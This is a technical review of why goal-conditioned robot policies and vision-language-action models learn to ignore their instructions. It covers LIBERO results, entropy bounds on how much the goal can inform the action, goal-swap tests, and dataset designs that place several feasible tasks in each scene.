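# Designing datasets and scenes so that an agent must use its goal input

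## How an agent with a goal input comes to ignore it

A goal-conditioned policy is a control program, usually a neural network, that chooses an agent's actions from an observation of the scene and a goal input that states the task. A navigating agent may get the coordinates of a destination or a written route as its goal input. A robot arm may get a photograph of the desired end state, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", or a bare task code such as "Task 5". One policy can then cover many tasks, and a person selects among them by changing the goal.

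Trained policies often act on the observation and give the goal little weight. If a robot with such a policy is asked to do something new in a familiar scene, it may well do what it practised there instead. The training data causes much of this problem, so much of the remedy is to change how people build datasets and scenes.

Most current robot policies learn by imitation. A human operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, and software records the camera images and the arm's movements at each moment. Behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, then fits a policy π to the recordings by minimising

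$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,g,a)\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o,g),\,a)\right]$$

where D is the set of recordings, o an observation, g the goal, a the recorded action, and the loss L measures how far the policy's action lies from the recorded one.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their builders take a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter language model that outputs actions as if they were words. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster variant that outputs continuous movements, several steps at a time. Two smaller models, π0 and its successor π0.5, also output continuous movements. All of these models inherit considerable knowledge of language, so one might expect them to follow instructions.

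### One task per scene

Suppose a laboratory wants a kitchen robot with three skills. On Monday, an operator sets up a counter with a cabinet and a mug and records fifty demonstrations of "open the cabinet". On Tuesday, the operator sets up a stove and a pan and records fifty of "put the pan on the stove". On Wednesday, the operator places a bottle beside a sink and records fifty of "pick up the bottle". The laboratory now has 150 correctly labeled recordings.

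If the instruction is "open the cabinet" in all fifty recordings of a scene, and the arm always moves to the cabinet handle, a network that looks only at the image can reach the same training error as one that also uses the instruction. Training therefore does not favor the network that uses both. When someone later restores the scene and asks for the mug, which was in view in every recording but was never the target, a network that learned to use only the image will still open the cabinet.

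A policy uses an observation shortcut when it ignores its goal input and chooses actions from what it sees, because what it saw in training predicted the goal. If fifty recordings of a scene all show the same task, the shortcut works, and it would work just as well with five thousand. Adding fifty recordings of a different task in that scene, such as picking up a mug, would make the shortcut fail. The same opening image would then come with two different movements, so a policy that ignored the goal would be wrong about half the time.

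*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "goal-driven collection" for the laboratory practice of having an operator repeat one task in a fixed scene. Each scene then has practically one instruction, so the instruction adds almost no information about the action beyond what the image already provides. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap, noting that a scene usually allows many tasks but demonstrations cover only a few of them. It also suggests that the architecture may contribute, since a typical vision-language-action (VLA) model receives a few dozen text tokens (units of input) and hundreds or thousands of image tokens. This is plausible, but the evidence for the data explanation is far more direct.

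### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of that evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. To study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another, they made groups of tasks that each vary one kind of knowledge. Researchers now mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

- **Spatial.** The robot always puts a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls stand in the scene, and the instruction picks one out by its position.
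- **Object.** The robot puts a grocery item in a basket, a different item in each task: the alphabet soup, the ketchup, the milk.
- **Goal.** The objects and their positions stay the same throughout, and only the task changes. The robot may have to turn on the stove, put the bowl on the stove, or put the wine bottle on the rack.
- **Long.** The tasks have several steps, such as turning on the stove and then putting a moka pot on it.

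In Spatial, Object and most of Long, each task has its own layout of objects and starting positions, so recognising the layout is enough to identify the task. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the opening image doesn't show which of them to do. The exception in Long is a pair of tasks set in the same living room, one with soup and tomato sauce and the other with cream cheese and butter, according to the task list in *SPA* (2024), a paper on visual representations for robots.

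Given these facts, a goal-blind policy, one that runs without its goal input, can average at most 10% on Goal and about 90% on Long if it carries out one task per episode. It could in principle reach 100% on Spatial and Object.

Standard LIBERO testing does little to expose a policy that ignores its goal input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers fine-tune a released model on ten instructions per suite and then test it on the same ten, character for character. The layouts also barely change. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) report in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* that LIBERO objects start within regions 2 to 5 cm across.

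In the original paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions of the Long suite with strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in learning. They concluded that the sentence embeddings (the numerical codes that stand for the instructions) served only to tell the tasks apart, as simple labels would.

### Training a policy that never sees the goal

To measure directly how much the scenes reveal about the goal, one can train a policy without the goal input and see how well it performs. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) used this method before VLAs existed, in *Shifting the Baseline*, on agents that move through simulated buildings. They took each published network, replaced one of its inputs with zeros, and retrained it with no other changes to the network.

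In Room-to-Room, an agent follows a written route through photographs of a real house. The full model reached its destination in 38.6% of trials in houses it knew from training, and without the route description it reached it in 30.6%. In new houses, the agent without the description succeeded in only 13.3% of trials, below the 16.3% of a rule that picks a random direction and walks a few steps. The agent without the description had evidently learned where routes in the training houses tend to go.

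One of the datasets that Thomason and colleagues tested was much harder to solve without the question. The scenes for its questions (such as "how many mugs are there?") were generated at random. A model that saw the scene but not the question got 43.5% right in new rooms, compared with 41.7% for always giving the most common answer and 88.3% for the full model. Thomason and colleagues recommended that every new result in the field include both ablations, one without language and one without vision.

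Lian and colleagues applied the test to VLAs. In three settings, they trained the same architecture, which joins the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to an action-generating network, with the instruction masked.

The first was RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The goal-blind policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the ordinary one in 47.8%. This small gap suggests that the ordinary policy made little use of its instruction overall, but the results varied by task. On the six tasks that end with closing a door or drawer, the goal-blind policy did slightly better (54.0% against 50.3%). On the four tasks that start from a plate, it did clearly worse (42.0% against 58.5%), so the instruction helped there. The ordinary policy also failed more than half the time overall, and frequent failed grasps make it harder to tell whether a policy was reaching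 for the right object.

The comparison is cleaner on LIBERO, where ordinary policies nearly always succeed. The goal-blind policy scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, close to the ordinary policy on all three and slightly ahead of it on Object. On Goal it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary policy. Its scores on Goal and Long are just below the highest a goal-blind policy can get, given which tasks share scenes. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much smaller VLA. Removing language cut its LIBERO average from 97.6% to 68.5%, with the largest drop on Goal.

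For the third setting, Lian and colleagues used BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings with far more varied scenes. During training, the goal-blind policy reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy, which received instructions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images, the goal-blind policy almost never succeeded, while the ordinary policy scored 55.2%.

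This collapse seems to be weaker evidence for the shortcut than the LIBERO result, though Lian and colleagues call it the key evidence. A loss of 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, and an average over a whole recording can hide the few moments when the arm commits to one object or another. The near-zero score came from a policy that was never given instructions. It suggests that whatever links between scene and action the goal-blind policy learned stopped working when the scenery changed. The policy that did have instructions succeeded in more than half the trials under the same change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had ignored them.

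Training a policy without the goal can show that the dataset contains a shortcut and roughly how well a policy can do by using it, but not whether a policy trained with the goal took the shortcut. Natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, offers a close parallel. Models that see only one sentence of each pair do well on some NLI datasets. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that when researchers edited the other sentence so that the right answer changed, models trained on full pairs still used it, even though the shortcut favored the original answer.

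A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a goal-blind policy scores low on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from language inference of trivial patterns that a model can find only when it has the whole input. LIBERO-Goal may have a similar shortcut. A policy needs the instruction there, but the wine bottle always stands in the same place, so the policy could learn to reach for that place when the instruction contains "wine bottle", without finding the bottle in the image. A test that removes the goal cannot detect this shortcut, which is called location lookup.

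### Deleting the goal from a trained policy

Fang and colleagues took the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs, all trained with instructions, and deleted the instruction at test time. The table shows their results beside those of Lian and colleagues, all as success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | present in training and test | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
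| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | absent from training and test | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | deleted at test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | deleted at test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | deleted at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

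OpenVLA-OFT without its instruction scores much like a policy that never had one. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports a similar split after translating the instructions into nine other languages. In Spanish, OpenVLA-OFT kept 97.8% on Object and fell to 11.2% on Goal. The earlier *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also blanked the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT and found Object unaffected, but it reported a significant drop only on Long, not on Goal, which does not fit the other results. It is hard to see how a policy without an instruction could do well on Goal, which has ten tasks in one scene, and the later measurements agree with Fang and colleagues.

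This test examines the network that people actually use, but the network never met an empty instruction in training. A collapse may mean that the policy needed the instruction's content, or only that the blank input disrupted it. π0 loses the most of the three VLAs, yet it often performs the task it was trained on instead of the one in a new instruction. When Fang and colleagues gave it a different, feasible instruction in familiar layouts (their LIBERO-CF benchmark), it completed the old training task in 45.0% of trials and the instructed task in 9.6%.

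A policy that succeeds without an instruction may ignore instructions altogether, or it may follow them when they are present and fall back on habit when they are missing. Telling these apart requires giving the policy a wrong instruction instead of none. Li and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for another task in the same scene and measured how much of its success disappeared. OpenVLA-OFT lost 2% of its success on the Object suite and 100% on the Goal suite, so on Object it was ignoring the instruction. Base OpenVLA, which has the same backbone and was trained on the same demonstrations, lost nearly all its success on every suite. Evidently, a dataset that allows a policy to succeed while ignoring the instruction does not force every policy to ignore it. However, failing under a wrong instruction does not show that a policy understood the instruction.

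A goal-swap test keeps the scene, changes only the goal, and records which task the agent then performs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran one on LIBERO. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, their policy performed the newly instructed task in 97% of trials, but in scenes where the layout identified it, the same architecture did so in 0%. The training recipe matters too, since π0.5 followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same episodes and completed neither task in 42%. Xie and Alanwar also trained a single policy on both kinds of scene, which might have taught it to read the instruction everywhere, but it followed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials where only the instruction identified the task and 0% where the layout did.

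## How much a dataset can make the goal matter

Xie and Alanwar's policy followed a changed instruction only in scenes where the scene alone did not determine the task in the training data. Before training any policy, one can calculate how uncertain the task is given each scene. This uncertainty is an upper limit on how much information the goal input can provide about what to do.

### Uncertainty in bits

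Entropy measures uncertainty. If goal g has probability p(g), the entropy of the goal, in bits, is

$$H(g) = -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

A goal that never varies has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely goals have 1 bit, and ten have 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(g|o) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the observation o:

$$H(g\mid o) = -\sum_o p(o)\sum_g p(g\mid o)\log_2 p(g\mid o)$$

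Imagine watching the recordings with the instructions hidden. After the opening image, H(g|o) bits of doubt about the goal remain. After the expert's action as well, H(g|a,o) bits remain. The difference is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the goal and the action have to do with each other beyond what the image already gives away:

$$I(a;g\mid o) = H(g\mid o) - H(g\mid a,o) \le H(g\mid o)$$

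The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If every scene has only one goal, H(g|o) is zero, so the mutual information must be zero too. Lian and colleagues apply this bound to robot data and call the result "information collapse".

Mutual information is symmetric, so this quantity also equals H(a|o) − H(a|g,o), which is how much the goal narrows down the action. This form shows how much reading the goal can lower a policy's training loss. Suppose the loss is logarithmic, so it is higher when the policy gives the recorded action less probability. The best goal-blind policy then has an average loss of H(a|o), and the best policy that reads the goal has an average loss of H(a|g,o). The mutual information is the difference between these losses, so when it is zero, reading the goal can't lower the loss.

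Lian and colleagues go further and write that the collapse prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction. That seems too strong, because the bound describes the recordings, and a policy may depend on its instruction even when training doesn't reward it for doing so. On LIBERO, base OpenVLA evidently depends on the instruction, since a wrong one ruins its performance on every suite.

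*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful version of this claim. For any policy, one can build a second that discards the given instruction and uses the one the scene implies. Where the scene determines the goal, the implied instruction always matches the real one in the recordings, so the two policies produce the same actions and have the same loss. They differ only when a person gives some other instruction, which the second policy ignores. The proof depends on which combinations of scene and goal occur in the data, not on the number of recordings, so adding demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change the result.

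### Different words for the same action

If an expert always acts in the same way given the same scene and goal, H(a|g,o) is zero and the mutual information reduces to

$$I(a;g\mid o) = H(a\mid o)$$

The goal then provides exactly as many bits of information as there are bits of uncertainty about the action. Suppose half the recordings of a scene have the instruction "pick up the mug" and the other half have "grab the cup", but the cup and the movement are the same in all of them. Counted as strings, the instructions have an entropy of 1 bit, but they give the policy no information about which action to take. To make the goal informative, a dataset needs goals that require different actions in the same scene. Even then, two goals may start with the same movement. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" both start with reaching for the bowl and differ only after the grasp.

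Human operators never repeat a movement exactly, so H(a|g,o) is above zero in real recordings. Random variation in how people reach for a mug makes the action less predictable without making it depend more on the goal.

Continuous movements also make these entropies hard to estimate. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, a method for adding new instructions and actions to existing robot data, get around this with a short list of simple commands such as "turn left" and "go forward". A program can read off the simple command c from the recorded action. Since c depends on the instruction only through the action, it can't carry more information about the instruction than the action does, which gives a lower bound:

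$$I(a;g\mid o) \ge H(c\mid o) - H(c\mid g,o)$$

At a junction where the data contains equal numbers of left turns, right turns and straight runs, and each instruction implies one of the three, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a vague instruction such as "explore the building" accompanies all three movements, H(c|g,o) rises and the bound falls. The mathematics establishes only how much there is to learn, and Glossop and colleagues assume, in what they present as a simple conceptual model, that raising this information makes a trained policy follow language better.

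### A worked example

An operator might record 100 demonstrations in each of two layouts of the same mug and bowl. The mug is on the left in layout A and on the right in layout B. Each demonstration has one of two goals, "pick up the mug" or "pick up the bowl". The more common goal is the mug in layout A and the bowl in layout B.

| Split of goals within each layout | Goal entropy given the layout | Highest goal-blind score |
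|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 50 / 50 | 1 bit | 50% |

In the first row, a goal-blind policy can always be right by recognising the layout. In the second, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A goal-blind policy does best by always choosing the layout's common goal, and it fails on the other 10% of demonstrations. In the third row, a goal-blind policy can only guess.

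All three datasets contain 100 demonstrations of each goal, so counting goals across a whole dataset would show perfect balance in every row, including the row where the instruction is useless. How much the instruction matters depends only on how the goals are split within each layout.

The scores in the last column assume that the tester requests goals in the same proportions as in training. If the tester requested both goals equally often in both layouts, a goal-blind policy would score only 50% in every row, which is a good reason to test that way whatever the training data looks like.

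For any number of scenes s, the goal-blind ceiling is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_g p(g\mid s)$$

which is the share of the commonest goal in each scene, averaged over scenes. With k equally common goals in every scene, it is 1/k. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula simplifies to the number of distinct scenes divided by the number of tasks. For LIBERO-Goal, with one scene and ten tasks, this gives the 10% that Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy almost reached. The formula assumes that a policy carries out one task per episode and that no single movement satisfies two goals.

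### Scene entropy

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional entropy as a design target for a simulated benchmark. Its scenes cover spatial relations, object properties, constraints on movement, and simple logic such as "if A then do B". Its scene entropy, H(T|S), is the conditional entropy defined above, with the training task T in place of the goal and a description S of the starting scene in place of the observation. The description covers the objects, the regions where they may stand, and visible conditions such as whether a bowl is empty, but not instructions or goals. Paraphrases of one instruction count as one task, so a designer can't inflate the entropy by rewording instructions. Random shifts of an object by a centimetre or two don't count as new scenes, because counting them would accidentally lower the entropy.

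RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. With equal numbers per task, a scene that hosts K of the 75 tasks contributes (K/75) log₂ K bits. Four scene descriptions host 16 tasks each, one hosts 7 and one hosts 4, so

$$H(T\mid S) = \tfrac{64}{75}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{7}{75}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{4}{75}\log_2 4 = 3.782 \text{ bits}$$

The main text of *RoboFollow* lists a fifth group of 16 tasks, which would bring the total to 91. This report uses the six groups in the paper's appendix, which are consistent with both the 75 tasks and the 3.782 bits.

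Guo and colleagues use the same method to get 0 bits each for LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites, 3.322 for Goal, and 0.200 for Long, where only two of the ten tasks share a scene. The average is 0.880 bits. A scene entropy of 3.782 bits is equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene, and 0.880 bits to fewer than two. Only LIBERO-Goal comes close to RoboFollow, and the other three suites lower LIBERO's average.

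RoboFollow's six scene descriptions and 75 tasks also imply that a policy that ignores its goal can succeed at most 8% of the time overall and 6.25% of the time in the spatial-relations scene. In that scene's training layout, π0.5 completed 6.3% of trials when given an empty instruction.

### Cues outside the scene description

High scene entropy is necessary for the goal to matter throughout a dataset, but it isn't sufficient, partly because a scene description is much coarser than a camera image. Suppose an operator uses layout A to record the mug task fifty times in the morning and the bowl task fifty times in the afternoon. The scene entropy is 1 bit. But if the time of day is visible from the shadows, an agent can infer the goal from the image, and the entropy given the pixels is close to zero. Recording the two tasks in random order would remove the correlation between the goal and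 the time of day.

If the image reveals everything in the scene description and more, then H(g|image) ≤ H(g|scene), because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. Counting can't determine how much lower H(g|image) is. No two camera images are identical, so a program that treated each image as its own scene would report 0 bits for any dataset.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created such a leak on purpose in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They split the observation into the part needed for the task and an irrelevant cue Z, and define the danger as I(T;Z) > 0 in training, meaning that Z partly predicts the task T. Their dataset had two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint. At test time they paired each task's instruction with the other task's viewpoint. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first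 closed.

The policies responded very differently to the same data. SmolVLA, a small VLA, never took the shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, it became the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. So whether a policy takes a shortcut that the dataset makes available depends partly on the network.

Large collections have unplanned leaks, where the scene reveals the task without the goal input. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) uses mutual information to examine the structure of such collections, and attributes their spurious correlations to limited diversity and fragmentation into sub-datasets. If one laboratory contributed all the drawer tasks and another all the cup tasks, the colour of the table may be enough to tell the two kinds of task apart.

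### Using the goal without finding the object

A policy can also make full use of the goal without connecting it to the objects in the scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares two idealised policies. A grounded policy finds the named object in the current image and acts on it. A lookup policy finds the most similar training instruction and repeats the movement paired with it. Both fit the demonstrations in LIBERO-Goal, where the objects always start in nearly the same places. Both also depend entirely on the instruction, so I(a;g|o) can't distinguish them.

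Chen and colleagues changed instructions and scenes in 381 trials of π0.5 to see which one real policies resemble. In 69% of the trials, the policy carried out a familiar behaviour: the scene's original task, another task from training, or a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. Excluding trials where the familiar behaviour could still be correct raises its share from 69% to 87%. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy often switched to the wrong trained task, so it was responding to the instruction.

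The arm also wasn't replaying fixed coordinates, since it followed the target when Chen and colleagues moved it 10 cm. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the object that had taken the target's place in all nine trials. The instruction selects a region, and the camera then guides the gripper to whatever object is there.

The same instruction must also require different actions in different scenes. That is, I(a;o|g) must be large too, and the policy must be able to see the differences between scenes. RoboFollow shows that high scene entropy doesn't ensure this by itself, since π0.5 completed 98.8% of trials in the trained layout of the spatial-relations scene but 42.5% after objects changed places.

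Similarly, a trained policy's actions can carry a lot of information about the instruction and still be wrong. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates this information by sampling the policy's actions under different instructions. A policy whose actions carry none can't switch tasks on request, but *ReSteer* also describes policies whose actions carry plenty because they respond to each instruction with a different wrong movement.

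### Testing the dataset and the policy

The score of a goal-blind policy is most useful when compared with the ceiling calculated from the scene descriptions. A score above that ceiling means that the images contain a cue that is missing from the descriptions, or that one movement can satisfy two goals. A low score is harder to interpret, because a policy that drops objects will also score low.

A goal-swap test measures the policy, not the dataset. The new goal must be feasible, and preferably within the agent's skills, or a failure may have nothing to do with the goal. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LIBERO-Object in *Ground, Guide, Act*, with 50 episodes per condition. OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the newly named object and lifted the old target in 94% of episodes. They also paired each run with one given an empty instruction. The policy lifted the same object first in 96%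 of pairs, so the new instruction rarely changed which object it lifted first.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether their policies could grasp the new targets. In trials with changed targets, π0.5 lifted the right object 40.0% of the time. When a separate controller first moved the open gripper to a point above the target, π0.5 succeeded 91.5% of the time. The policy could usually grasp the new targets, but it had been going to the wrong place.

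The companion test, for location lookup, is to swap the positions of two objects and keep the instruction the same. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies both tests to a policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. The arm reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes after the name in the instruction changed, and grasped the relocated fruit in only 3 of 18 after the swap.

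Success rates don't distinguish between choosing the wrong object and failing to handle the right one. Fang and colleagues therefore report a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if it doesn't finish the task. On the spatial part of LIBERO-CF, π0 had a grounding rate of 70.9% and a success rate of 34.4%, so many of its failures came after it had reached the right object. Contact is a lenient criterion, though, because π0 also touched the old training target in 37.1% of the same trials. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so it must sometimes have touched both objects. *RoboFollow* instead uses an intent score for attempting the right thing at each stage and an execution score for completing it.

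A tester should also score the new goal and the old one separately. A policy that follows the new instruction in 10% of trials may be performing the old task in the other 90% or doing nothing recognisable, and the two problems need different remedies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts committed approaches to each object as well as completed tasks, in simulation and on real robots. The table gives results from three of these studies, as percentages of trials.

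| Study | Policy | Setting | Event counted | Newly named object | Old training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-CF | contact | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | π0.5 | LIBERO-CF | contact | 30.8 | 65.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Object | lift | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | committed approach | 13.0 | 86.5 |
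| Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | real robot | committed approach | 10.8 | 80.8 |

The events differ between rows, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but reverting to the old task is the main failure in all of them. Looking inside the network can't replace these tests. Simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the policies' internal activity could identify the newly named object with high accuracy, even though the arm usually went to the old one.

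To test how much the old target contributed to the failures, Fang and colleagues removed it from the spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20% to 40%.

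## Placing several feasible goals in each scene

When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar target from a scene, policies reached the newly named object more often. Dataset builders can instead keep the familiar target in training scenes and record other tasks in those same scenes, so that a policy can't succeed by ignoring the goal.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, worked out such tasks for the simulated scenes of LIBERO. The general procedure has four steps.

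1. Fix a starting scene, including the objects, their positions and the pose of the arm.
2. List what the scene allows. Pair every object the gripper can hold with every place it could go, and add actions such as opening a drawer. If two identical bowls are present, add a description that singles out each one.
3. Discard the combinations that can't work. Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that the gripper can grasp the object and reach the destination, and that the software can detect success.
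4. Restore the starting scene and record demonstrations of every remaining task from it.

Suppose a scene contains a mug, a bowl, a plate, a stove, a high shelf and a drawer. Placing the mug or the bowl on the plate, stove or shelf gives six tasks, and opening the drawer makes seven. If the arm can't reach the shelf, five remain. With equal numbers of demonstrations for each task, a policy that ignores the goal can succeed at most 20% of the time, and the opening scene leaves log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about the goal.

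Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure for a simulated two-armed robot in *Beyond Linear Decodability* and called the result RoboTwin-IF. Their software chooses a scene's objects to meet the requirements of all its goals at once, because changing one object later can spoil another goal. For instance, replacing a blue object with a second red one may leave "the red mug" clear but makes "the red object" ambiguous. The software also fixes the layout before it selects a goal, so the arrangement can't reveal the goal. After each trial demonstration, it tests the success conditions of every goal in the scene. It accepts a task only if the requested goal, and no other, is met in at least two of three attempts.

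These checks are strict and can reduce a scene with several tasks to just one. Ji and colleagues began the last stage with 208,155 tasks in 81,396 layouts, about 2.6 per layout, and accepted 68,214, fewer than one per layout on average. A builder should therefore count the goals in each scene after removing the rejected tasks.

### Early versions in simulated worlds

Researchers used scenes with several possible goals to train simulated agents to follow instructions well before VLAs. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a world built on the video game Doom. In each episode, a program drew one of 55 training instructions, such as "Go to the green torch", and put one matching object and four others in the scene. Reaching any object ended the episode, with a reward for the right one and a penalty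 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored the instruction and walked to any object would be right about one time in five.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built *BabyAI*, a two-dimensional grid world in which each task combines an instruction with a starting state. In the simplest level, the agent must go to the only object in a room, and they point out that it can do this without understanding any language. A later level adds other objects, so the agent needs the instruction to know where to go. A scripted bot can demonstrate every level, so new combinations of scene and instruction take almost no effort to add.

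Even with suitable scenes, success also depended heavily on the agent's architecture. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised imitation learning's success rate on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4% with three small architectural changes.

### Designs for real robots

On a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back after every demonstration, which encourages people to record one task many times before changing anything. *DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using nine tasks that share a scene. A red apple, a green apple and a watermelon sit on a cluttered table with a small gray bowl, a large red bowl and a light gray box, and each of the three objects can go in each of the three containers. The dataset has 100 demonstrations of each task.

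All nine tasks use the same objects and containers, so a goal-blind policy can average at most 11.1%. Ren and colleagues trained several policies of similar size from scratch and tested each task 30 times. They report average success rates of 86.4% for their own policy, 78.5% for Octo, which processes instructions and images together in one transformer, and 57.0% for Diffusion Policy, which produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. All three scored far above 11.1%, so they clearly used the instruction. A fourth policy, HyperZero, averaged only 18.5%, but it often closed its gripper on air, so we can infer little from its low score about whether it chose the right object.

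Ren and colleagues built this test to support an architecture in which one network receives only the instruction and produces all the weights of a second network, which receives only the robot's observations. They argue that this design rules out an observation shortcut. But the first network could produce the same weights for every instruction, and if each training scene had only one task, those weights could fit the recordings well. The grid of tasks makes that solution fit the recordings poorly in any architecture, including Octo's.

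They also report that Octo and Diffusion Policy often reached the right place with the gripper at the wrong angle, which they interpret as a sign of shortcuts. It looks more like a motor control problem, because a policy can't consistently find the right object among several without at least partly using the instruction.

*HapTile* (Alian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding design for a dataset that combines camera images with touch. Each of its 38 tasks has two target states, and the instruction specifies which one to produce. In the pouring task, for example, the robot must tilt a bottle over one of two bowls. Operators recorded both versions from identical starting conditions, with 30 to 60 demonstrations per task. If the two versions are equally common, the opening scene leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal, and a goal-blind policy can produce the correct target state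 50% of the time.

Alian and colleagues note that pairs like these would let a tester check whether a policy follows language or defaults to one outcome. Their experiments compared policies with and without touch, so how the pairing affects instruction following is unknown. They also recorded all their data in one laboratory scene, with the same background and lighting.

### Evidence that shared scenes make policies use the goal

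In Xie and Alanwar's goal-swap experiments, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always followed a new instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene, but almost never did in LIBERO-Object, where each scene has only one task.

They also altered the instructions to see how much of the wording mattered. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy did just as well with paraphrased instructions. It completed the requested task in 74% of trials when only the content words remained and in 67% when 30% of the words were missing. With gibberish or no instruction, it did a default task, such as turning on the stove, and completed the requested one in 10 to 13% of trials.

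In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found the same ordering in other VLAs. They gave policies an empty or wrong instruction and counted how often each still completed the scene's original task. When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 (3 billion parameters) completed the original task in 50% of trials on Object and 0% on Goal. X-VLA (1 billion parameters) did so in 60 to 90% on Object and 4 to 10% on Goal. π0.5 completed its task in 29 of 30 trials in which the instruction told it not to.

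How much removing the instruction hurts performance depends on the policy. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well on Object without an instruction, while SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to zero. Yet a version of SmolVLA trained for the simulated benchmark MetaWorld scored 82% on its easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. Grant and colleagues conclude that the type of task predicts which instructions a policy can do without, but not how badly it will fail without them.

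These comparisons can't establish the cause, because the suites differ in more than scene sharing. Xie and Alanwar tried to isolate it by adding a shortcut to LIBERO-Goal. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so that the image alone was enough to identify the task. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images. The shortcut was not enough to make the policy ignore its instructions. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

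Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already distinguish the tasks by their instructions, so learning to use the square would have helped little. If so, a shortcut must be easy to learn as well as available before a model will use it. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because some of Gerigk and colleagues' policies did learn to use the camera viewpoint.

#### Training on pairs with the same first image

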